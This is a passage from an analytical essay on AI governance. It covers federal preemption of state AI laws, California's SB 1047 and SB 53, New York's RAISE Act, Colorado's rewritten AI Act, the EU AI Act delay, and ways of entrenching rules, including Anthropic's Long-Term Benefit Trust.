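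Some people on the safety side wanted an early deal. Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argued that as AI became a bigger political issue, the industry's allies and safety advocates would both lose influence to groups that understood the technology less well, so they should strike a bargain while they still could. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that safety advocates should offer only narrow preemption in exchange for federal rules on frontier models, because a reputation for betraying partners would leave them without allies in later fights. The FRONTIER Act is close to the bargain Transformer wanted, though a federal floor would be better still for safety advocates. Waiting has helped them so far, but the country has gone without any of the federal rules an early deal might have brought.

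It is harder to tell whether the defeats used up political capital. Transformer argued that they had made Trump look weak and would make him wary of the industry's advice. But he signed the executive order within days, and the attempts in Congress continued. The midterms offer better evidence of declining influence. Hashim reports that the industry's campaign group Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered that night, while groups favouring AI safety did well, though voters had many other reasons for their choices. The defeats seem to have made preemption harder to achieve without discouraging further attempts.

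### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

The campaign for stricter state laws also began with a defeat. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency, incident reporting and outside verification. Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

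| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Written safety plan, with a public version | Required | Required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

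Wiener dropped the provisions that would have limited what a developer could release and kept most of those that require it to explain its practices. Bullock observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

In New York, supporters made similar concessions without losing a bill first. The RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, but only once legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought much of the text into line with SB 53 and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. The amended law kept the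 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave the state's financial regulator some power to write further rules. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The power to veto a bill can therefore be enough to win concessions. Hochul won roughly the same concessions in six months that Newsom won in a year, and the supporters of both bills ended up with similar laws. Levy describes a wider pattern in which governors blocked or derailed broad AI bills and legislators returned with narrower ones.

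Illinois raised the requirements again with SB 315, which builds on the California and New York laws and adds an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Wiener had sought audits in California's SB 1047 but went without them in SB 53, so supporters won in Illinois a requirement they had conceded in California.

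The audits may be weak. Bullock points out that developers choose and pay their auditors, and that the law holds auditors only to "generally accepted" standards without explicitly empowering any agency to write more detailed ones. He expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. He proposes federal rulemaking as a remedy, which is one reason he supports a federal law despite his objections to the June draft.

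Other states may go further. Trahan writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. The retreat from SB 1047 looks less permanent than it did in 2025, when its supporters had given up the ban on release, the shutdown requirement and the audits. Two of the bill's central ideas, a duty of care and a way to stop the release of dangerous models, reappeared in the Senate negotiations of September 2026 as part of the terms for overriding state laws.

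### Three state laws against one act of Congress

The repetition argument assumes that each attempt has a real chance of success. That chance seems to have fallen close to zero for a moratorium with no federal standard, but the chance of passing some kind of preemption may well have risen because its supporters changed what they asked for. Their persistence kept the issue before Congress, though the most likely result is now a law that many of them would have rejected in 2025. Supporters of state regulation also had to ask for less after their first defeat, and doing so got them three laws.

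Those successes have less reach than a federal one. If each of the three states independently has a 10% chance of repealing its law in a given year, the chance that all three do so that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A 5% chance that Congress overrides all three laws at once that year would be fifty times as high. Passing similar laws in more states makes it less likely that separate repeals will remove them all, but it doesn't protect them from a shared cause such as a federal override.

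The states could not reverse such a loss by themselves. Under ordinary preemption, if California passed SB 53 again, the new law would be as void as the old one. To restore the law, its supporters would need the House, 60 senators and the president to agree. Bullock worries that a broad version of preemption could lock in a decent 2026 federal framework indefinitely, even after more capable models had made it inadequate, because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones.

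The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that if preemption takes effect before the federal rules and assessors are in place, developers could be subject to neither state nor federal rules for a time.

Floor preemption would remove most of these dangers, since a weak, late or outdated federal rule would leave stricter state laws in force. But courts would then have to decide what counts as stricter. A state law might require faster incident reports than the federal law but less thorough audits. Judges who compared the two laws as a whole could strike down the reporting deadline along with the audit rules, while the deadline would survive a provision-by-provision comparison.

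## Colorado and the European Union: rules reopened before they took effect

Legislatures often pass a complicated law a year or more before it applies, so that companies can prepare and regulators can write the detailed rules. In the meantime, opponents can try to change a law that nobody has yet had to follow. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any of its duties applied. The European Union postponed its main duties on high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to apply. In both places, the approaching start date made legislators more willing to loosen the rules, although the EU kept most of the duties it delayed, while Colorado dropped several of its most important ones.

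### Two years of attempts in Colorado

Colorado's act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make or strongly influence decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment by an automated system. According to an overview on the legal site Mondaq, the act also required risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. These duties were due to start in February 2026.

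Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but said he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry, and he urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. Anyone who wanted a looser law therefore knew from the start that he would probably sign one.

In the regular session of 2025, a bill to amend the act failed for lack of agreement. At a special session that August, legislators again could not agree on new duties, so they postponed the act's start date to June 30, 2026. A working group began drafting a replacement that autumn.

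Opponents also went to court. xAI sued in April 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), and the Justice Department also challenged the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the old act that summer.

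On May 14, Polis signed SB 26-189 to replace the act, which would have applied 47 days later. No court had decided whether the old act was lawful. The new act had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Its sponsors included Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who had also sponsored the 2024 act.

### What the replacement kept and dropped

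| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people |
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | No such duty |
| Risk management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Every year | Not required |
| Information from developers for the companies using their systems | Required | Required |
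| Notice to the people affected | Required | Required |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data, and human review | Required, with review where feasible | Required |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The replacement shifts the job of looking for discrimination from companies to the people their AI systems assess. Under the 2024 act, a company that used AI to screen job applicants would have had to examine the system every year, even if nobody had complained. Now a rejected applicant will learn what part the system played and can ask a person to reconsider. An applicant can spot a wrong employment date this way, but can't tell from their own case whether the system rejects older people more often than younger ones.

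Ordinary discrimination law still applies to these decisions. In discrimination suits, developers and the companies using their systems share liability according to fault (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). But someone has to discover the discrimination before suing over it, and the annual assessments would have made it easier to discover.

Supporters of the change argued mainly that the old act was too costly. *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, reports widespread concern in the technology industry that the old act would drive companies out of the state. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) counts the risk programmes and annual assessments among the old act's most burdensome requirements. The duty of care was also vague, since a company could not know in advance how much testing a court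 would consider reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results.

That description is too generous. Explaining or reviewing a decision remedies only one decision at a time, and most of those rights were already in the 2024 act. The replacement made some of them more precise but removed the duties to test for problems beforehand. The title of DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the change more accurately.

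Nobody can settle the dispute from experience, because the old act never took effect. There are no records of what the assessments cost companies or how many biased systems they caught. Colorado's legislators had only forecasts, whereas Anthropic had worked under its policy for more than two years before rewriting it.

### A second round over the detailed rules

The replacement law is due to apply from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general's department has been writing the rules that define its terms. On August 11, 2026, the department proposed two tests, one stricter than the other, for when a tool "materially influences" a decision. A company whose tool falls below the chosen threshold has no duties under the law to the people affected.

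In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the test that the department adopted in its October draft but objected to the accompanying presumption. If a reviewer sees the tool's output and reaches the same conclusion, the tool is presumed to have materially influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise. Crenshaw thinks this penalises accurate tools, because a careful reviewer will often agree with them. But without some presumption, companies could escape the law by having an employee approve every recommendation, and outsiders would struggle to prove that the review was a formality.

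EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked instead for stronger rules. They can win back only part of what the rewrite took away, because the attorney general can define the remaining duties strictly but cannot restore by rule the assessments that the legislature removed.

### Europe's timetable and the missing standards

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

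Companies can most easily show that they comply with the high-risk rules by following harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and an extended one that August, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the timetable. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

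In July 2025 dozens of European companies called for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman publicly ruled one out. That November the Commission itself proposed a postponement, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the lack of standards, guidance and national authorities as the main reason for delay, because compliance would cost more than expected without them. It estimates that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, and it did not expect them to change the act's effect on fundamental rights.

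The last claim is hard to accept for the delay itself. If a badly tested system denies someone a loan in 2027, that person may have lost a protection that the original timetable would have provided, even if the same duties apply later. Starting without standards would have imposed real costs on companies, but the Commission did not weigh them against any estimate of how waiting would harm the people these systems assess.

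### What the EU adopted

Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), and the Council approved it on June 29. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied on August 2.

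| Rule | Original act | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Directly under the AI Act | Under machinery law, with matching requirements due by August 2, 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it |
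| Systems in high-risk areas that the provider considers low-risk | Provider registers them | Provider registers them with fewer details |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | From August 2, 2026 | Until December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI that produces sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | From August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

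The amendment also narrows the definition of a product's "safety component," which determines whether many built-in AI systems are high-risk. A feature that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's proposal. The Commission had proposed replacing companies' duty to train staff about AI with a duty on governments to encourage such training, and abolishing the registration requirement in the table. Legislators kept both requirements in weaker form. They cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four, and they added the bans on deepfakes and abuse material after a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office powers to inspect and fine companies over many systems built on their own general-purpose models.

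Legislators chose the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal. That proposal would have let the high-risk rules start earlier if the Commission found that enough standards or other support had become available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final text fixes the start at those dates, which gives companies certainty but prevents the rules from beginning sooner if the standards arrive early.

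For some systems, the delay could be permanent. The high-risk rules generally exempt a system that was on the market before they began to apply, until its maker significantly changes the design. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

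### Why a close deadline weakens resistance

Refusing to loosen a rule already in force leaves it unchanged, but when a legislature refuses to postpone a law that has not yet taken effect, the law takes effect. The alternative to a delay is then enforcing duties that companies and regulators are not ready for, and legislators will give up more to avoid this as the start date approaches.

Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers mean laxer rules, an approver's ideal point is 30 and the law, with proper preparation, would be at 20. In the basic agenda-setting model, the approver will accept nothing laxer than 40. If missing standards make the law as burdensome as a rule at 5, the approver will accept anything up to 55, although it still prefers 30. The example understates how bad the unprepared law is, because confusion adds costs without the protection that a stricter rule would bring.

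This pressure can help whoever decides what else goes into the bill that contains the delay, including people who want to tighten the law. In its position paper *AI omnibus* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE complained of an "adopt now or lose the delay" dynamic, in which legislators would rush through modest amendments because they needed the new dates. The association wanted a separate bill for the postponement and more time to negotiate larger changes. Parliament, however, used the same urgency to win the deepfake ban, which might have taken longer to pass as a separate bill.

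The people responsible for preparing a law may also control the proposal to postpone it. The Commission requested the standards, owed companies guidance, and alone could propose the amendment. There is no sign that it fell behind on purpose, and DIGITALEUROPE attributes the slow work on standards to the subject's novelty and complexity. But an agency that disliked a law could weaken it a great deal by preparing slowly, before it had to persuade anyone to change the text.

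### Whether one delay leads to another

Defenders of a law usually have to win every time opponents try to weaken it, but this is partly reversed before the law takes effect. Defenders then need to win only once, because the law applies if legislators refuse a delay. Once companies have spent the money to comply, they have less reason to seek repeal. Opponents have to win another delay before each new deadline, unless they replace the law in the meantime.

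That exception gives delays much of their value. Suppose that at each deadline a law has a 50% chance of starting, a 30% chance of another postponement and a 20% chance of giving way to a weaker law. The weaker law eventually wins with probability

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

compared with 20% at the first deadline alone. The rest of the time the original law does start, perhaps after several postponements.

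Colorado fits this pattern well. Legislators could not agree on a weaker law before the first deadline, so they postponed it, then replaced the act before the second. Had the act taken effect in February 2026, they might still have rewritten it later, but by then companies would have carried out some assessments, and the public would have had something to judge the companies by.

Business groups soon asked for more time under the replacement as well. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the attorney general at the end of October. Crenshaw's first choice was for the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules were published. The department kept the January 1 start date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw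 objects that this promise doesn't bind anyone. To those opposed to an extension, it looks like a partial delay that required no vote. The January 1 date was still in place on November 20, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

Under the EU's new regulation, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays". DIGITALEUROPE says that companies typically need at least twelve months to adapt once the EU has formally adopted a standard. By that estimate, standards for rules that start on December 2, 2027 would need to be in place by December 2, 2026. In late October, the European Parliament's briefing listed one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Industry therefore already has the main argument it would need for a second postponement, though legislators may be less patient the next time.

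The extra time also allows critics to seek changes to the act's requirements. DIGITALEUROPE wants to move the high-risk requirements for all regulated products into the separate laws for each sector, as the EU has now done for machinery. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act regulates too much, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Critics like these regard the postponement as a first step, so they have good reason to press for further changes before December 2027.

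### Erosion or repair

Colorado gives the repetition argument some of its best support so far. Legislators twice failed to agree on a looser law before passing one, and the governor had wanted changes all along. But between the failures and the success, the federal government joined the opposition, a court intervened, and the working group produced a text that both parties could support. Repeated attempts kept the question open until then, but nobody can say whether they would have succeeded without these changes.

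Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the rewrite, the federal preemption campaign and the EU delay to a wider worry about overregulation. The EU deal can't have started the process in Colorado, since the working group had begun months earlier. The two more likely had a common cause. If so, counting Colorado and the EU as separate successes for repeated attempts would exaggerate the evidence.

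The best test of whether a delay repairs a law or weakens it is whether the law's duties survive. A shortage of standards justifies starting a requirement later, but not dropping it permanently. By this test, most of the EU's postponement is a repair, but systems that reached the market first will escape the rules, which is an important exception. Colorado's change went well beyond what a lack of preparation could justify. Its defenders have to show that annual assessments were a bad idea in themselves, and they have no results to cite because the rules had not taken effect.

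The EU's duties on general-purpose models raise a question about how much the missing standards mattered. These duties took effect on schedule in August 2025, although the Commission has not even requested standards for such models. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the omnibus did not postpone the duties. They include the act's main provisions on catastrophic risk, which require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. In place of standards, the Commission relies on the voluntary Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical way to comply.

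Writing a code for a small group of large developers is easier than writing one for everyone who sells hiring software or medical devices. But the AI Act also let the Commission issue common specifications, which can substitute for standards, and its own guidance for high-risk systems. The regulation that postponed the rules lists both among the things that were late.

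## Entrenchment and limits on trying again

Colorado's legislators replaced the state's AI Act by the same procedure they had used to pass it. A rule that its makers can change this easily lasts only as long as they want it to. The usual remedy is entrenchment, making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. The rule's makers can require more people to agree to a change, make changes take longer, limit how often anyone may propose them, or allow only changes that make the rule stricter. All of these measures have worked somewhere, but determined opponents have also found ways around them.

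### Requiring more people to agree

A supermajority requirement makes any one attempt less likely to succeed, so it weakens the premise that every proposal has a real chance. It doesn't limit the number of attempts, and if one succeeds, the same requirement makes the old rule harder to restore.

Opponents can sometimes get around a supermajority requirement by passing an ordinary law. From 2011, British law generally required two-thirds of all MPs to agree to an early election. Boris Johnson asked for one three times in autumn 2019 and fell short each time. The day after the third vote, his government brought a bill to set an election date, which needed only an ordinary majority. Two smaller parties had already shown interest in this route, so the Labour opposition could no longer count on preventing an election, and it gave way. The bill passed by 438 votes to 20, enough to have met the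 two-thirds requirement. Parliament repealed that requirement in 2022.

The US Senate removed a supermajority requirement for nominations without changing the text of the rule. Ending debate on a nomination used to take 60 votes. In 2013 Democrats voted 52–48 to overrule the presiding officer's reading of the rule, so that a simple majority was enough for most nominations, and in 2017 Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominations. Ending debate on most bills still takes 60 votes, probably because both parties expect to be in the minority again.

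An outside veto is more secure, because the people it restrains can't vote it away. But an outsider who is no stricter than the existing approvers adds nothing to a strict rule. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed".

### Making change take longer

Sweden's parliament can amend the country's constitution by a simple majority, but under the long-standing rule it must pass the same text twice, with a general election between the two votes. This protects well against a short-lived scare. In the earlier example, the strict player whose ideal point rose for one year would agree to the first vote and refuse the second.

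Requiring two votes with an election between them does much less to prevent changes that have lasting support, and parties can shorten the wait by holding the first vote late in a parliamentary term. Swedish legislators approved an amendment allowing limits on terrorist groups' freedom of association shortly before the September 2022 election, and approved it again that November. A proposal must normally reach parliament at least nine months before the election, but five-sixths of the constitutional committee can waive this rule. In 2023 an official committee recommended requiring a two-thirds majority at the second vote, so that a narrow majority that survived one election could not change the constitution alone.

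Requiring two votes can also increase the share of time a rule is loose in the long run. In the two-way model, a rule that opponents loosen with probability 0.1 each period and defenders restore with probability 0.01 is loose 91% of the time in the long run. If both sides need two independent successes, the probabilities fall to 0.01 and 0.0001. The chance that the rule is loose after 20 periods drops from 82% to 18%, but the long-run share rises to 99%. Squaring reduces the smaller probability by a larger factor, so the requirement hurts the side already less likely to win.

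### Limiting how often anyone may ask

A resubmission limit makes attempts harder to repeat by barring or delaying a proposal like one recently rejected. If a proposal to weaken a commitment has a 10% chance each time, opponents of the commitment who try once a year for 21 years have an 89% chance of winning at least once. If they may try only every seven years, they get three attempts and a 27% chance. But they will save those attempts for good moments. If that raises their chance to 30% each time, their chance of winning at least once is 66%.

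The best-known limit on trying again in business applies to shareholder proposals at a company's annual meeting. Under thresholds that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2020, a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the past five years, the latest vote was within the past three, and support was too low. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. In 2025 the SEC put a rewrite of the whole shareholder-proposal rule on its agenda.

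These thresholds save time, but similar ones would do little to protect a safety rule, because they stop proposals that were likely to fail anyway and let through the narrowly defeated ones, which have the best chance next time. Repeats are also hard to define. Until 1983 the SEC's limit covered only "substantially the same proposal", so shareholders could avoid it by changing the wording slightly. The SEC then extended the limit to proposals on the same subject.

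Massachusetts imposes the same waiting period after narrow and heavy defeats. Its constitution bars a citizens' initiative that is substantially the same as a measure on the ballot at either of the two previous state elections, so a measure that loses in 2022 can't return until 2028. The bar applies "either affirmatively or negatively", so the losers also can't use an initiative to reverse a measure that has just passed. It therefore protects whatever voters decided, whether they chose a strict rule or a lax one.

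The limit does not apply to the Massachusetts legislature. In 1998 voters approved public funding for candidates who accepted spending limits, and legislators repealed the law in 2003. Opponents of an AI rule can likewise choose among Congress, state legislatures, courts and agencies, and if one were closed to them, they would turn to another.

Northern Ireland's limit is simpler because it applies to one specified question. After a vote on whether to leave the United Kingdom and join Ireland, the British government must wait at least seven years before calling another. The rule is untested because there has been no such vote since the law took effect in 1998. It also protects only a vote to stay, since a majority for joining Ireland would lead to a transfer of sovereignty and make a second vote irrelevant. Parliament could shorten the wait by ordinary legislation, though doing so would breach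 a term of the 1998 peace agreement.

The House of Commons has a much older rule against voting twice on the same question in one session. On March 18, 2019, Speaker John Bercow applied it to Theresa May's Brexit deal, which MPs had rejected by 230 votes in January and by 149 on March 12. Bercow said the government could not bring back substantially the same proposition. On March 29 the government asked MPs to approve the withdrawal agreement without the accompanying declaration on future relations. Bercow allowed the vote, and MPs rejected the agreement by 58 votes.

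The ruling delayed a third vote by days and made the government change what it put to MPs, but the government conceded little in doing so. A government with a majority could also have set the rule aside, or avoided it by ending the session and starting another. The shrinking margins suggest that repetition was working, but the approaching deadline for leaving the EU may explain them just as well.

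In the fight over preemption, a similar limit might have barred the defence-bill attempt of autumn 2025, which offered little beyond what the Senate had just rejected. It would probably have allowed the FRONTIER Act, because that bill had federal duties and narrower preemption. Such a limit works best when it requires a better offer before another attempt. It could not stop a company's board from loosening its framework at the first request.

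### Letting a rule move in one direction

An anti-backsliding rule allows tightening but blocks loosening, which directly counters the assumption that tightening fails to offset loosening. Congress added one to the Clean Water Act in 1987. When a factory or sewage plant renews its permit to discharge waste into a river, the new permit generally can't set looser limits than the old one.

Under the act's exceptions, the agency issuing the permit may loosen a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if new information would have justified a looser limit originally, or if the agency made a technical mistake. It may also do so because of events the permit holder could not control or reasonably remedy, or because the holder installed and properly ran the required equipment and still missed the limit. Revised regulations do not count as new information, so an agency can't relax its own guidance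 and then cite the change to justify a looser limit.

A framework with the same exceptions would have allowed some of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The company had learned that its quick biology tests no longer separated dangerous models from safe ones, which is new information about how to test. Competition is a much weaker reason for dropping the pause. Anthropic could still have called its rivals' progress an event beyond its control, so who rules on such claims matters more than how the exception is worded.

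California's legislature can't amend a voter initiative without another public vote unless the initiative allows it, and many initiatives allow only amendments that further their purpose. Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative regulating insurance prices, has this limit and also requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. When legislators exempted one kind of insurance, the state's Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995 because it did not further the initiative's purpose. Proposition 24, a 2020 privacy initiative, lets legislators strengthen it by a simple majority.

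Voters can entrench a lax rule in the same way. Also in 2020, ride-hailing and delivery companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating most drivers as employees. Legislators can amend it only by a seven-eighths vote and only in line with its purpose. An AI company with enough money could sponsor a measure that was labeled a safety law but blocked anything stricter. Federal law could still preempt even a strict initiative. SB 53 lacks an initiative's protection against amendment, because legislators wrote it and can loosen it by an ordinary vote.

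### Whether one legislature may bind the next

In Britain and the United States, lawyers have traditionally held that a legislature can't make its statutes harder for a later legislature to repeal. Under this doctrine, if Congress passed an AI law that required a two-thirds vote of each chamber to repeal it, the next Congress could ignore the requirement. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the doctrine in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). They argue that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways, for example by borrowing money that later taxpayers must repay. Ordinary laws also outlast the majorities that passed them, because repeal requires the agreement of both chambers and usually the president. Posner and Vermeule would therefore treat entrenchment as a normal policy tool, with benefits and drawbacks for legislators to weigh.

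Their argument has some force for AI. A developer has more reason to spend heavily on security, and a safety group has more reason to accept a compromise, if the other side can't reopen the deal next year. Without entrenchment, both have to discount any promise that depends on who wins the next election.

In a 2003 reply, John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky objected that entrenchment prevents voters from changing policy by changing their representatives. A majority that expects to lose power also has the strongest temptation to entrench its policies. After the November 2026 midterms, Republicans had about two months left in control of Congress. If they could have found the votes to preempt state AI laws broadly and require a two-thirds vote for repeal, they could have kept those laws void long after losing both chambers. Borrowing is a poor analogy here because a later legislature that repays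 an old debt can still write whatever AI law it likes.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport propose a compromise called symmetric entrenchment, in which a rule is as hard to adopt as it is to repeal. A law that takes a two-thirds vote to repeal would need a two-thirds vote to pass. Illinois's audit law, which passed almost unanimously, would have qualified, but the ten-year moratorium, which the House passed by one vote as part of a budget bill, would not have. Symmetric entrenchment would prevent a bare majority from entrenching its preferences, but it wouldn't prevent a large majority from entrenching a mistake.

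### Entrenchment without a special rule

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue that politicians entrench policies through formal barriers and also by changing who has power and what people want to defend. A spending programme creates beneficiaries who will fight its repeal. Franklin Roosevelt reportedly financed American pensions from payroll contributions so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". A change in who can vote affects every later election. Levinson and Sachs note that the law treats formal entrenchment as suspect but tolerates informal methods that can have similar effects.

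The Illinois law could create a small constituency of this kind. It will require independent audits from 2028, and the firms that sell them will have an interest in keeping the requirement. They won't necessarily want it to be strict, because they can earn fees from superficial audits too. Safety staff inside a company may defend a commitment more sincerely, especially if they took the job because of it, but their employer can dismiss them.

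Informal entrenchment can also protect lax rules. Once thousands of businesses rely on cheap access to a model, restricting that access takes something from all of them. Investors who paid for an expected rate of growth also have a stake in keeping the rules lax, and they are often richer than the people who would benefit from caution.

### What Anthropic's trust can block

A company can bind itself in ways that a legislature can't. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets a company's charter require the consent of a particular class of shares for any corporate action. Anthropic could therefore have required its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any loosening of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Instead, the board has to consult the trust but may ignore its advice.

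The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Through a special share, it elects and can generally remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which decides the other three seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's share filing denies the trust authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If directors loosened the safety policy, the trust could replace those it elects, but that is a drastic response to one bad clause.

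Even the trust's majority is conditional, because it needs further approval to fill one of its four seats on the seven-seat board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), based on reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat and put it to a vote of employees. The same applies if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is on the committee, which gives a member of management a say in whether the trust gets the majority it is meant to use to oversee management.

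Employees might side with the trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But much of their wealth may depend on its share price. They will vote on certain limited matters through their own class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The trustees are better protected from pressure than the directors. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and Anthropic says it designed the arrangement to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. But the arrangement also makes it hard for anyone outside the trust to replace a trustee who is passive or too close to management. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the law professor Kevin Frazier calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI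 safety body.

### Who can change the trust

An entrenched arrangement is only as secure as the procedure for amending it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, with the required share rising over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism, stressed that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily investors could override the trust.

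Much of this was still unclear three years later. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, written shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust consented. But loops inferred that the non-public trust agreement must contain a way to dissolve the trust.

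The structure has already changed once in favour of the founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that the company asked its shareholders in 2026 to approve the special founders' share. This share leaves the trust's four seats in place and protects the company from investors who want faster profits, but it also increases the power of the executives the trust is supposed to check. The filing provides for the possibility that the trust's share will cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility". Stokel-Walker notes that changing the structure would still take substantial agreement from several parties.

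Ordinary shareholders can do little to force a tighter policy. If the founders oppose a shareholder proposal and every other vote is cast, the proposal can win at most 49.9%. Under the SEC's thresholds, it would then need about 10% of the ordinary shareholders' votes to be eligible for resubmission after one attempt, 30% after two and 50% after three. Here the resubmission limit would hinder people trying to strengthen a safety rule, although it might seem to protect such rules.

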